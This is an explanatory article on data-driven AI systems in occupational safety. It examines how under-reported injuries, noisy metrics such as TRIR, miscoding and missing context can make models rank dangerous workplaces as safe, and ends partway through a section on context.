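# Data-driven AI in workplace safety: data quality, context and the black-box problem

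## Safety systems that learn from data, and the decisions they make

Data-driven safety systems are computer programs that use patterns in past records to estimate danger at work or respond to it. Employers, insurers, machine makers and labour inspectorates use them to rank building sites by accident risk, choose which workplaces to inspect, detect missing hard hats on camera and stop machinery. Critics object that the programs produce results with no check on whether the records are sound or what they mean at a particular workplace, and that the people concerned cannot see how the programs reach those results (the "black box" problem). Both objections use terms from occupational safety and machine learning, two fields that developed separately.

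### Hazards, risks and controls

A hazard is a source of potential danger, such as an unguarded blade, a solvent or a forklift. Risk combines the likelihood that people will come into contact with the hazard, the likelihood that contact will harm them, and the severity of that harm. The same forklift poses a much greater risk in a crowded aisle than in a locked shed.

Safety professionals rank remedies for hazards in the hierarchy of controls. The best remedy is to remove the hazard. If they can't do that, they substitute something less dangerous, then add a physical barrier or other engineering control, then change how people work, and only then hand out protective equipment. Remedies near the top depend less on people doing the right thing every time. A fixed guard over a blade, for example, still protects workers who are tired after a double shift or have forgotten their gloves. The ranking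 applies to software too, so even a sophisticated camera that beeps at workers without hard hats is only helping to enforce the lowest-ranked remedy, protective equipment.

### A rule somebody wrote, and a rule fitted to examples

Some robot arms must stop when a person walks up to them. The conventional safeguard is a light curtain, a row of beams across the approach, and an engineer writes the rule that cuts the power if anything breaks a beam. The engineer also has to work out where the beams go. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the arm needs half a second to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the curtain must stand at least 0.8 metres from the arm, plus a margin. Anyone with a tape measure and a stopwatch can check this. However, the curtain also stops the arm for a stray pallet, and it can't detect a person who is already standing inside it.

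A data-driven system uses a camera and learns to detect people from a large set of pictures of the area around the arm. Somebody has marked each picture "person" or "no person". This mark is the label, the recorded outcome that the program has to predict. The features are the recorded inputs, here the brightness values of the pixels. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so nobody has to write a description of what a person looks like. Howard (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the future of work, describes how a network learns from images. It gives weights to different elements of the picture, produces an answer, adjusts the weights if the answer is wrong, and repeats the process thousands of times.

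Once trained, the program gives each new picture a score, say between 0 and 1, and an engineer picks the threshold score at which the arm stops. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A worker standing upright in a yellow vest scores 0.97, and the arm stops. A worker in grey overalls, kneeling behind a crate in a posture rare in the training pictures, scores 0.41, and the arm keeps moving. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would protect him, but it would also stop the arm for a coat on a hook that scores 0.42. After a week of such stops, the production manager will want the threshold raised again. These figures are invented, but anyone who sets such a threshold faces the same trade-off between missing workers and stopping the arm needlessly.

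Older artificial intelligence was more like the light curtain than the camera. Howard describes "expert systems" in which programmers tried to anticipate every possible outcome of a problem with an exhaustive set of hand-coded rules; with machine learning, computers infer their own rules from data. In practice, the two mix. The instruction "if the score exceeds 0.5, stop" is a hand-written rule applied to a trained model's score. That rule is as easy to inspect as the light curtain, but the model that produces the score is hard to inspect.

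### Six kinds of decision

The broadest use is scoring sites or tasks for risk. In May 2025 LH, South Korea's public housing corporation, and KALIS, the country's infrastructure safety agency, agreed to develop a "Construction Accident Prediction AI". They planned to distribute it to the private sector by 2026 (Financial News, 2025). Such systems are appealing because they could reduce the reliance on subjective expert judgement that, according to *Developing an Integrated Construction Safety Management System for Accident Prevention*, makes construction risk assessments less reliable.

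Labour inspectorates have a related problem because they cannot visit every enterprise and must choose which to inspect. Norway's authority supervises over 220,000 enterprises, according to *Norwegian Labour Inspectorate's risk-based-strategy* (2024), a case study from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. Work on using machine learning to select enterprises for inspection goes back at least to Dahl, Søberg and Eskov's lecture *Risk-based labour inspection by means of machine learning* (2017).

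Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Labor Deploys AI for Industrial Accident Prevention* describes a model that South Korea's labour ministry unveiled in March 2026. Officials trained it on the accident and supervision histories of about 3 million workplaces, and it picks out the roughly 19,000 (0.6%) with the highest predicted risk. The ministry puts the model's predictive performance 52% above that of the existing method, in which staff assign points by hand. In a retrospective comparison, the ministry used data available as of December 2024 to draw up a list by each method, then counted the working days that the listed workplaces lost to injury in 2025. Workplaces on the hand-scored list lost 1.93 million days, while those on the model's list lost 2.94 million, or 52% more.

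So the workplaces the model selected did go on to lose more days to injury, but it is less clear how much better that makes the model. Total lost days rise with headcount, so a list tilted towards large employers would do well on this measure regardless of working conditions. And if inspectors acted on the hand-scored list during 2025, their visits may have reduced the losses at those workplaces. The ministry calls this an initial model and still plans to review its practical applicability.

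Decisions about protective equipment are smaller and much more frequent. *Using AI to Enhance OEHS* (2025), guidance for occupational and environmental health and safety professionals from AIHA, the US association of industrial hygienists, describes cameras that recognise whether workers are wearing the right gear. Some of these systems disengage machinery if a worker is not wearing it.

Warnings of fatigue or bad posture come mostly from devices worn on the body. AIHA mentions helmets, wristbands and glasses that track vital signs and tiredness, and says that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, was field-testing AI-powered safety glasses. It also describes a 2021 experiment in which Donisi and colleagues fitted seven healthy volunteers with motion sensors, had them lift loads, and trained several algorithms to sort the lifts into risk classes. The training labels came from the revised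 NIOSH Lifting Equation, a formula experts use to score a lift from factors such as load and reach. The algorithms were therefore learning to reproduce the formula's ratings from motion data, which could save a lot of measuring but would also carry over any fault in the formula. AIHA takes the results as evidence that the method predicts physical risk accurately, but a test on seven healthy people doing set lifts is weak evidence that it would work for a warehouse crew ten hours into a shift.

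Stopping a machine is the decision with the least room for error. Collaborative robots, or cobots, work in the same space as people without the traditional cage. Howard lists the protections that the International Organization for Standardization set out for them in 2016: monitored stopping, guiding the robot by hand, controlling its speed and distance from people, and limiting its power and force. If the sensors miss somebody, the limits on force reduce the harm from a collision.

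The last decision is made in safety documents. AIHA lists chemical risk assessments and written respiratory protection programmes among the documents that a safety professional can have a large language model draft. A large language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, trained on huge amounts of text to generate text.

### Advising and acting

Some of these systems advise a person, and others act on their own output. CDC's *Algorithms and the Future of Work* sorts workplace algorithms by whether they describe what happened, diagnose why, or forecast. All three types produce information that a person may use or ignore. A cobot's stopping control, however, directly stops the arm or lets it move, and nobody has time to review its output first. Engineers call this control a safety function, meaning a function whose failure can directly endanger people.

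Whether a safety system only informs people or takes action itself depends more on how it is installed than on the model it uses. The same helmet detector can sound a buzzer at one factory, send a note to a supervisor at another, and cut the power to a saw at a third. AIHA also describes software agents that carry out several such steps in sequence. One such agent detects a spike in an airborne contaminant, notifies the worker, texts the safety team and drafts an exposure notice for the clinic. AIHA's guidance also considers agents that clearly take action themselves, by switching on a ventilation fan or withholding a work permit.

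Advice can also become a decision without anyone intending it. EU-OSHA's *The future role of big data and machine learning* concludes that combining artificial and human intelligence is likely to be the ideal way to target inspections, and Norwegian inspectors do apply their own expertise alongside the data. But an inspector who receives a list of 19,000 workplaces can apply that expertise only to the workplaces listed. Any dangerous workplace the system missed would be among the other 2.98 million, which the list gives inspectors no reason to check.

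### The complaint, stated so that evidence can test it

Howard's 2019 commentary is an early statement of the black-box complaint in the occupational safety literature. It carried some weight because he directed NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, though a disclaimer notes that the views are his own. He wrote that the lack of transparency in machine-learning methods can impair users' trust in a decision-support system's output, and suggested adding modules that explain its conclusions in terms users can follow. He also warned that a skin-cancer classifier trained only on light skin will perpetuate existing health disparities. He wanted a thorough safety and health review before any such system entered a workplace.

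Howard did not have a workplace case. The skin-cancer example comes from medicine, as do most of the successes he cites for decision support. On safety management he mostly asks questions, such as whether software could recognise a near miss before the workers do. The complaint therefore came into occupational safety as a reasonable inference from other fields. It consists of three claims, each of which could be false for a given system.

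- **The system does not assess its data.** AIHA defines data quality by accuracy, completeness, validity, consistency, uniqueness, timeliness and fitness for purpose. It argues that a person analysing records by hand would often notice missing or malformed entries, while AI can take them in and process them with no opportunity for correction. The claim fails where somebody has built in checks that catch the errors that matter.
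- **The system does not know the context.** A pattern that held where the records came from may mean something else on another site, and the fact that makes the difference may appear nowhere in the data. Evidence that a system works equally well at workplaces it was never trained on would count against this.
- **People cannot see how it decides.** AIHA's glossary describes a black box as a system whose internal workings are a mystery to its users. The Korean ministry says it designed its inspection model to give reasons for each choice. If those reasons are accurate and officials can use them, the claim is wrong there, or at least much weaker.

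A fair test also compares the trained system with the rule or person it would replace. A simple door switch does not assess its data either. If it jams in the closed position, the machine runs with the door open unless an engineer has added a second check. Human inspectors misjudge unfamiliar sites and cannot always say why they distrust an employer. The decision about what to install should depend on whether the trained system does worse on these points.

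### "Trained algorithms" and old hazards

Sadowski (2025), in *You vs. the Robot Factory*, an article with NIOSH funding in AIHA's magazine, offers a way to run that comparison with tools that safety professionals already own. He finds "artificial intelligence" too vague to be useful, since it covers any software that people perceive as mimicking human abilities, and proposes "trained algorithm" for an algorithm that somebody created from a training data set. An algorithm has no physical substance, he argues, so it cannot directly create a new physical, chemical or biological hazard. It alters the risk from things that were already dangerous. A self-driving forklift presents the same collision hazard as one with hard-coded software, but the likelihood and circumstances of a collision change. (Stress is different: Sadowski holds that algorithms can cause psychosocial hazards directly, by changing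 how work is organised.)

This fits the definitions of hazard and risk well, but it can sound more reassuring than it should. A robot arm could always crush somebody. When a factory removes the cage around the arm because it has sensors and software, workers are more exposed to it.

Much of the assessment can go ahead without knowing how the software works. Assessors can use incident reports and compensation claims to judge the forklift's collision risk, and ordinary air measurements to compare an algorithm-driven ventilation system with a conventional one. Sadowski would add questions about the algorithm itself, and his ventilation example shows why. Developers might have trained the system in dry California, so that it malfunctions in humid Florida. Its cameras might fail to recognise some workers because the training sample was unrepresentative. Or the system might work properly, but workers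 might override it because nobody has explained its behaviour to them, and so lose its protection from a hazard.

Sadowski also considers the top of the hierarchy of controls. If cameras are there to shut off machinery when somebody enters a restricted area, he asks whether a laser curtain or a door with a switch might be safer. He based his framework on an informal literature review and conversations with colleagues, and presents it as a starting point for research. His examples are hypothetical, so they show how harm could occur but not how often it does.

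### What a count of the literature can settle

*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, November 2026) is the broadest survey so far. It is a scoping review by a NIOSH-led team that included Howard, so it maps what people have written on the subject without weighing how strong each finding is. The team found 25,925 records in a database search, read 622 in full and kept 216 sources, which they sorted into 14 categories of potential hazard to workers. Job loss and labour market disruption had the most sources (120), followed by stress and fatigue from intensified work (99) and threats to workers' autonomy and voice (93), while physical trauma had 27.

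None of the 14 categories is named for opacity or poor data, but this does not mean the literature found no problem with either. Schulte drew up the categories before the review began, and the review did not add or change any. The team also excluded material solely about using AI in safety practice, except where it was associated with adverse effects on workers, and that exclusion applies to many of the systems described above.

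Schulte and colleagues treat poor data and opacity as causes of the harms in their categories. Under physical trauma, they report that AI systems may be especially prone to malfunction outside the setting they were designed for, or when inputs differ from the training data. Under inequities, they discuss biased databases, data collected without context, and a lack of transparency that makes discrimination harder to detect. The phrase "black box" appears in a passage on protecting workers' sense of identity, where the remedy is explainable AI, and again in a list of proposed industry standards. Sadowski's scheme would treat poor data and opacity in much the same way, since an opaque program or a bad data set injures people only by altering the risk from a machine, a chemical or a manager's decision.

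The review offers little evidence on whether any of this leads to more injuries. It cites a correlation of 0.717 between businesses' adoption of AI and workplace accident rates across EU member states in 2021. The correlation is high, but it compares whole countries, and those where firms adopt AI quickly may also differ in their industries or in how fully employers report accidents. Schulte and colleagues do not claim causation, and they describe most of their sources as anticipatory, inferential, reflective or speculative. Fewer than half of the studies proposed any control for the hazards they discussed, and almost none had tested one.

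## Data quality: how errors in safety records reach a model's conclusions

Many workplaces do not record every injury, so a model trained on injury records learns from incomplete data. Some of the gaps do little harm, but others make a dangerous site look safe, and nobody can find those by studying the records alone.

### Fitting to the labels

Suppose a company wants to predict injuries at two sites with 1,000 workers each, and has last year's injury log for both. It labels each worker 1 if the log shows an injury and 0 if it doesn't. For simplicity, assume that nobody gets hurt twice and that the model's only feature is the site. Training then means choosing one predicted probability of injury for each site.

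The training software starts from some candidate number, say 0.05. It subtracts the candidate from each worker's label, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all 1,000 workers. Then it moves the candidate in whichever direction lowers that average, and stops when no move lowers it further. If the log shows 36 injuries at site A, the average error of a candidate q is

(36 × (1 − q)² + 964 × q²) ÷ 1,000

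which is smallest at q = 36 ÷ 1,000, or 0.036. The best-fitting probability is always the share of workers with a recorded injury. Developers often use a different error measure, log loss, but its lowest point is in the same place. A model with many features does roughly the same sum for each group of workers that its features cannot tell apart.

Every label has the same weight in this sum, whether it is true or false. A worker who broke a wrist and told nobody has the label 0, just like a colleague who had no accident, and the software reduces its error by predicting that both are safe.

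### How the more dangerous site comes out safer

Now suppose that site A really had 40 injuries and its workers reported 90% of them (36), while site B had 60 and its workers reported 40% (24). The fitted probabilities are 0.036 for A and 0.024 for B. A manager who sends the safety team to the site with the higher predicted risk will choose A, although a worker at B is one and a half times as likely to get hurt. Training favors the wrong probability for site B because it fits the recorded injuries better, with an average error of 0.0234 for the false 0.024 compared with 0.0247 for the true 0.060.

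As long as nobody reports an injury that didn't happen, the general relation is

probability of a reported injury = probability of an injury × probability that an injured worker reports it

The model estimates the left-hand side, but its users read the result as the probability of an injury. If workers everywhere reported 60% of their injuries, each prediction would be 40% too low, but the ranking would still be right. The ranking can be wrong when reporting rates differ by a larger factor than injury rates. Here B's injury rate is 1.5 times A's, but A's reporting rate is 2.25 times B's. The model would rank B as more dangerous only if workers there reported more than 60% of their injuries.

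Extra features can make this worse. Perhaps workers at A report more injuries because A has a nurse on site. A model with "nurse on site" among its features will associate nurses with injuries and predict a higher risk for the next site that hires one.

More data of the same kind doesn't help either. With 1,000 workers at each site, B will by chance have more reports than A in about one year in twenty, and the model will then rank the sites correctly. With 100,000 workers at each site and the same reporting habits, this almost never happens, so the model will rank them wrongly nearly every year.

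Developers normally test a model on records held out from training. That test can't find the fault, because the held-out records come from the same two sites with the same recording habits. Next year's log will again show about 36 injuries at A and 24 at B, and the model will look almost perfectly accurate. *Advancing safety analytics* (Ezerins, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) cites a Carnegie Mellon model built on 112 million safety observations, together with incident data, from over 15,000 work sites. Its predictions matched "actual" incidents with an R² as high as 0.75, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the test counts only incidents that somebody recorded, so a model could score well by finding dangerous sites, sites that record incidents honestly, or some mixture of the two. The same doubt applies to the South Korean inspection model, whose test relied on lost working days reported to the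 authorities.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Random error is a different problem, and more data does fix it. The standard American measure of a company's safety is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. An injury is recordable if, for example, it needs medical treatment beyond first aid or keeps the worker off the job. Companies use TRIR to choose contractors and judge managers, and a developer looking for a label to train a model on will find it in almost any safety database.

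Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, worked out how much of this number is luck. They treat each hour of work as a trial with a tiny, constant chance of injury, and use a standard formula for the range in which the true rate plausibly lies. For rare events and 95% confidence, a count of k injuries gives a range of about

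k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k + 0.96)

A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.0, but its true rate could be from 0.18 to 5.66. This uncertainty makes companies hard to compare, as two of the paper's invented examples show. One company has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and the other has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. Chance could easily account for this nearly twofold difference, because the ranges for the true rates, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, overlap.

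The range narrows as hours worked increase. At a TRIR of 1.0, it runs from 0.43 to 2.34 after 1 million hours and from 0.88 to 1.13 after 50 million. But the formula accounts only for chance. Suppose a company's true rate is 2.0 and its workers report half of their injuries. After 50 million hours, its recorded rate would be 1.0, with a narrow range of 0.88 to 1.13 that is far below the true rate.

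Hallowell and colleagues also analysed 15 years of monthly figures from ten construction companies. They concluded that changes in TRIR were 96–98% random, that past rates predicted future ones only with at least 100 months of data, and that TRIR had no association with deaths. These findings deserve some caution because the paper comes from the Construction Safety Research Alliance, which its member companies fund, and because it reports 3.26 trillion worker-hours of data. That would mean about 11 million full-time workers at each company, so either the units or the count must be wrong. The interval arithmetic doesn't depend on this figure. Hallowell and colleagues take the lack of association with deaths as evidence that minor injuries and deaths have different causes. They may be right, but a rate that partly measures willingness to report would also correlate poorly with deaths.

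More data can help with only one of these two kinds of error. Pooling records from more sites or years can reduce the effect of noisy labels, although serious injuries are so rare that even this may not be enough. With labels like site B's, pooling even decades of records can make the estimate very precise without correcting what it measures.

### What "good data" means for a safety record

In *Establishment-level occupational safety analytics*, Foreman, Friedel and colleagues (2023) borrow five dimensions of data quality from health care. Four match items on AIHA's list: completeness, correctness (AIHA's accuracy), currency (timeliness) and concordance (consistency). The fifth, plausibility, rules out unbelievable values, such as a 34-hour shift.

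Ezerins and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, use a shorter list: validity, reliability and variability. They include variability because a model can't learn what separates injured workers from uninjured ones if almost nobody in the data has an injury.

Unrepresentative data is another source of error, especially in camera systems. Fisher, Flynn and colleagues (2023), in *Occupational Safety and Health Equity Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, report that machine vision meant to prevent collisions between robots and people often fails to recognise darker skin tones. The error rates they quote, up to 35% for darker-skinned women and 12% for darker-skinned men, come from facial analysis, not collision avoidance, so the size of the problem on a warehouse floor is still unknown.

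"Completeness" covers two faults that need quite different remedies: blank fields in injury reports and injuries that nobody reported. Blank fields are easy to see, but an unreported injury leaves no blank in the log. Site B's log could have every field of all 24 reports filled in correctly and still be missing 36 injuries.

### Counting injuries that nobody recorded

Researchers have measured how many workplace injuries go unrecorded in the United States. *Comparing Workers' Compensation claims with establishments' responses to the SOII* (Nestoriak and Pierce, 2009) explains that the main official source on nonfatal injuries is the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects reports from employers. The survey leaves out some cases by design. Ruser (2008), an assistant commissioner at the bureau, listed the self-employed, public-sector workers,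 and workers in households and on small farms, along with most illnesses that take years to appear. A model trained on such data would rate a dusty job as safe if the only harm it caused was a lung disease that appeared after retirement.

Researchers use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many of the cases the survey should include are missing from it. They compare the survey with records from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, linked individual cases in the two sources for six states from 1998 to 2001. In Washington State, the survey accounted for 110,312 cases with lost working time, and 104,664 of them (95%) were also in the compensation records. If the compensation records also included 95% of all such cases, the 200,254 cases they contain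 would imply a total of about 211,000. On that estimate, the survey found 52% of the cases, and about 5,000 were in neither source.

Boden and Ozonoff then adjusted for differences in age, industry, type of injury and so on, which changed the results only a little.

| State | In workers' compensation | In the bureau's survey | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 93% | 55% | 96% |
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 97% |
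| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 88% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 92% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 84% |
| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 87% |

For model training, the differences between states matter more than the average. Compensation records held 93% of Washington's cases and 65% of Minnesota's, so Minnesota's true injury rate could be 1.4 times Washington's without appearing higher in those records. The survey has the opposite bias, because it found a larger share of cases in Minnesota than in Washington. Two developers could train the same model, each on a different one of these official sources, and get opposite biases.

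These figures probably underestimate how many cases are missing. The calculation assumes that a case's chance of appearing in one source is independent of its chance of appearing in the other. Boden and Ozonoff doubt this, because at some workplaces the same person fills in both sets of forms, and an injury that nobody mentions to a supervisor will very rarely reach either source. If appearing in the survey multiplies the odds of a compensation record by five, the estimated share of cases in compensation records drops to between 45% and 85%, depending on the state, and the survey's share to between 37% and 71%. Boden and Ozonoff say that measuring how strong the dependence is would take further assumptions or a third source.

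Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006) had more sources for Michigan in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed By the Current National Surveillance System?*, and their estimates depended heavily on the matching method. They first matched individual workers who had been off work for more than a week in 1999–2001. The survey missed 61% of the cases found in either the survey or the compensation records, and 68% of the total estimated by capture–recapture. They then matched companies across five databases, assuming as much overlap between each company's cases in different databases as the numbers allowed. With this method, the survey missed only 26%.

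In the company match, the survey's estimate came to 94% of the total in agriculture but 45% in transport, communications and electrical services. These shares differ by a factor of 2.1, close to the invented 2.25 between sites A and B, so the reversal in the example could happen with realistic numbers. Coverage was 90% for injuries and 50% for illnesses, so a model trained on the survey would also tend to underrate hazards that cause illness.

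The size of the undercount remains in dispute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* reports that studies of this type found undercounts of 20% to 70%, while other research found a small one. The bureau's follow-up work, summarised in *BLS Research Into Completeness of Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, found no single prominent cause. One contributing factor was that the survey was less likely to capture cases from late in the reporting cycle, so a model with the calendar month as a feature could learn that work gets safer towards the end of the year. The state figures are also more than twenty years old. They are good evidence that reporting can vary enough to reverse a ranking, but they are not a sound basis for correcting a log from 2026.

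### Wrong codes, wrong hours and near misses

An injury that does reach the log can still be miscoded before it reaches a model. Much of the information is in short written accounts, such as "slipped on wet dock, struck elbow", which someone has to convert into codes before a program can count them. According to The Synergist's *Programmers Develop AI Solutions to Read, Classify Injury Records*, NIOSH considers this work slow and prone to human error. *Artificial Intelligence Crowdsourcing Competition for Injury Surveillance*, by Webb, Siordia and colleagues, describes NIOSH's search for an algorithm to do it. According to ISHN's *Artificial intelligence crowdsourcing competition for injury surveillance*, the agency's baseline program coded 82% of accounts correctly, an internal contest raised this to 87%, and an international contest with 961 submissions raised it to nearly 90%.

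At 90% accuracy, a program still gives one account in ten the wrong code. Mistakes spread evenly across categories mostly blur the differences between them. But a program might file every fall from a lorry bed under vehicle accidents, which would make the count of falls too low at depots where workers climb on lorries. The accuracy figure could be the same in both cases. It presumably also measures agreement with codes that people had assigned, so a program that repeats a coder's habitual mistakes is scored as correct. Dividing the work between algorithms and people is more promising. Foreman and colleagues describe a study of 15,000 compensation claims in which two algorithms together reached 87% accuracy and left 32% of the cases for people to code.

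An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by hours worked, and the hours can be wrong too. Agency workers are a likely source of error. Boden and Ozonoff excluded temporary employment agencies because one business may report an agency worker's injury to the survey while another reports it to the compensation system. Suppose a site has 100 employees and 50 agency workers, each working 2,000 hours a year, and 6 recordable injuries, 4 of them to agency workers. The true rate is 4.0 per 100 full-time workers. If the site records all the injuries but only its own employees' hours, its rate is 6.0. If the agency records both the hours and the injuries of its workers, the site's rate is 2.0, so contracting out the dangerous jobs has halved the site's recorded rate without making the work safer.

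Even accurate records of overtime can mean different things in different departments. Ezerins and colleagues describe one department that counts overtime as time beyond eight hours in a day and another that counts time beyond forty hours in a week. An employee who works four ten-hour days has eight hours of overtime in the first department and none in the second. A model that uses overtime to predict fatigue would make different predictions for two employees who worked the same schedule.

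Near misses, events that could have hurt somebody but didn't, appeal to developers because they are much more common than injuries, but they are recorded only if somebody chooses to report them. Ezerins and colleagues give several reasons why people don't: they think the event is unimportant, they forget to stop work and write it down, or they fear retaliation. Some people also fill in safety forms without looking, which is called "pencil whipping". The paper offers these as explanations and doesn't measure how common each is. Still, a site with 200 near-miss reports a month may be chaotic or may have a supervisor whom people trust, and a model can't distinguish the two from the count alone.

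Ezerins and colleagues acknowledge these errors but add that big data usually has such volume that "trends are often still useful". This is fair for random error but wrong where some sites report more candidly than others, as the 100,000-worker version of the example shows. Foreman and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same people, later wrote that it is inaccurate to assume data are valid and reliable just because they are "big". Both papers recommend that companies first assess their readiness by looking at the quality of their data, their technical staff and systems, and whether employees take part in reporting. A company that did this well might learn that it shouldn't train the model yet. The advice comes late for some, as Açikgöz, Bergman and colleagues (2024) already had over 300 articles to review in *Establishment-Level Safety Analytics*.

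### Data cascades

A developer who knew all this could still build a bad model, because the people who handle data often have little time for the work and get little credit for it. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people who build AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They worked in fields where errors can hurt people, such as cancer detection, road safety and landslide detection. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes further problems later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project.

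The percentages describe people the researchers found through networks and developer communities, so they aren't an estimate for the whole industry, and none of the listed fields is occupational safety. The mechanisms carry over easily, though. Developers trained eye-disease models on clean images, and the models failed in use when there were specks of dust. A slight movement of a roadside camera stopped another system from detecting traffic violations. A camera above a loading bay also gets dusty and shifts on its bracket. The physical failures the researchers studied took up to two or three years to emerge, almost always after the system was in use.

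A case from wildlife conservation is very similar to site B. A team in India trained a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers said the predicted locations were wrong, and most of the poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. If the patrols had followed the model, they might have crowded into some areas and left poachers free to work in others. A labour inspectorate that sends inspectors wherever past records show injuries runs the same risk. The developers learned of the gap only because people who knew the area disagreed with the output and somebody listened to them.

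Sambasivan and colleagues also found that developers lacked good measures of data quality and used the model's accuracy instead. Accuracy is an especially poor substitute when incidents are under-reported, because a model can predict the reports accurately and still rank the sites in reverse order of risk.

### What software can check

Programs can also check records for some errors. Sambasivan and colleagues list many such tools, including Data Linter, which inspects a data set for likely problems and suggests fixes, and a validation system that looks for anomalies as data flow into a model.

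The simplest checks are validation rules. A rule can reject an injury dated before the worker's first day, flag two reports with the same name and date, or refuse a form without a body part. It can also enforce a single definition of overtime if someone has written one down. Such rules catch many of the missing and malformed entries that worried AIHA, and do so more reliably than a tired person reading a spreadsheet. But they can't detect reports that were never filed, and Site B's 24 reports pass every test.

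Outlier detection looks for values far from the rest. It will catch a noise sensor stuck at zero, or a site that entered its hours in thousands. It may also flag a site whose reports fall by half in the month after managers introduce a bonus for injury-free weeks, but it can't determine whether injuries fell or people stopped reporting them. If most sites in a company under-report, the outlier is the site that reports accurately, and a developer who removes outliers automatically would delete the most accurate data.

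Noise-robust learning methods are designed to limit the effect of wrong labels on a model. One approach is to add imperfections deliberately during training. Some of the developers in the interview study did this with noisy images, so that their models would cope with poor ones later. Another approach is to estimate how often labels are wrong and correct for it. Suppose the company learns that its workers report 60% of injuries overall, and that this is true of sites A and B combined. Dividing each site's recorded rate by 0.6 gives 60 injuries per 1,000 workers at A and 40 at B. The total of 100 is correct, but the two sites' rates are swapped, because the recorded rates already ranked the sites in the wrong order and dividing both by the same number preserves that order.

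The correction therefore needs a separate reporting rate for each site. Models of missing reports try to estimate both the chance of an injury and the chance that somebody reports it, but the log contains only the product of the two. A rate of 24 reports per 1,000 workers fits 60 injuries with 40% reported, 40 with 60% reported, or 30 with 80% reported, and more computing can't show which is right. A developer can get a single answer by adding an assumption, for instance that sites with the same machinery have the same true injury rate. The answer is then only as reliable as that assumption, which can't be tested with the log.

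A well-designed system may catch typing errors, duplicates and broken sensors better than a person, so AIHA goes too far in saying that AI processes bad data with no opportunity for correction. The complaint does hold for reporting bias, which more checks of the same kind won't correct.

### Getting information from outside the log

A second source that doesn't depend on the employer's log can separate the number of injuries from the rate of reporting. Suppose a local clinic treated 30 of site B's injured workers last year, and 12 of them also appear in B's log. The log then contains 40% of injuries, so its 24 reports imply 60 injuries, which is the correct number. Doing the same for site A would allow the ranking of the two sites to be corrected.

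The example assumes that the clinic's patients were no more likely than other injured workers to have told their employer. If bolder workers are more likely both to see a doctor and to file a report, 18 of the 30 patients might be in the log. The estimate would then be 40 injuries, and B would look no worse than A. This dependence, which troubled Boden and Ozonoff, usually makes the estimate too low.

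Every outside source has its own gaps. Emergency-department records don't go through the employer, but ISHN's *Can ER data help assess occupational injury underreporting* points out that many injured workers go elsewhere for treatment, some don't mention that the injury happened at work, and staff don't always record it. Surveys of workers also bypass the employer. Boden and Ozonoff cite one set of household interviews that put injury rates in private industry at 1.4 times the bureau's estimate. A company could run a small survey of this kind by asking a random sample of workers at each site, in confidence, whether they got hurt last year and whether they reported it. A few hundred honest answers would be better evidence of how A and B rank than another million rows of the log.

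The U.S. count of work-related deaths suggests that combining sources can work on a national scale. According to Rosenman and colleagues, a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey missed half of all acute work-related deaths. For deaths, the bureau replaced the survey with a census that draws on many sources and doesn't depend on the employer knowing of the death or answering a survey. As of 2006, nobody had built an equivalent for nonfatal injuries, which are far more numerous and easier to conceal.

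Developers can also choose a label that doesn't rely on injured people reporting their injuries. CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR*, a list from Hallowell's research alliance, includes work from 2023 on assessing the controls on high-energy hazards, such as work at height. An observer can see whether a worker on a roof has a working anchor, regardless of the site's reporting culture. But observers have their own biases, and they see only what happens while they are there.

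Whichever source a developer uses, checking the data once before launch isn't enough, because a model can change the records it learns from. Boden and Ozonoff note that employers may already fear that a high injury rate will bring an inspection. Once an inspectorate ranks workplaces by predicted injuries, an employer can get off the list by making the work safer or, more cheaply, by discouraging reports. The next version of the model will then train on logs that leave out the unreported injuries.

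## Context: why the same pattern can mean different things at work

A safety log can be free of all these faults and still mislead the people who use it. A chemical plant might record every injury, code each one correctly, count its hours properly and find one injury in 10,000 entries into storage tanks. That figure could mean that the tanks pose little danger, or that they are deadly and the workers take great care. Choosing between these explanations requires context, meaning the facts about a workplace that determine what a record means there. The log may contain none of these facts, and better data quality would make the figure more exact without supplying them.

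Missing context can lead to a wrong conclusion when existing precautions hide a hazard, when a model is used in conditions unlike those in its training data, or when something happens that its designers didn't plan for.

### Precautions that hide a hazard

The best-known case comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these rules gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. The rule looked wrong because doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia.

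The pattern in the records was real, though. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a 2017 talk, Caruana recalls that this explanation came from doctors on the project, who also thought people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and get help sooner.

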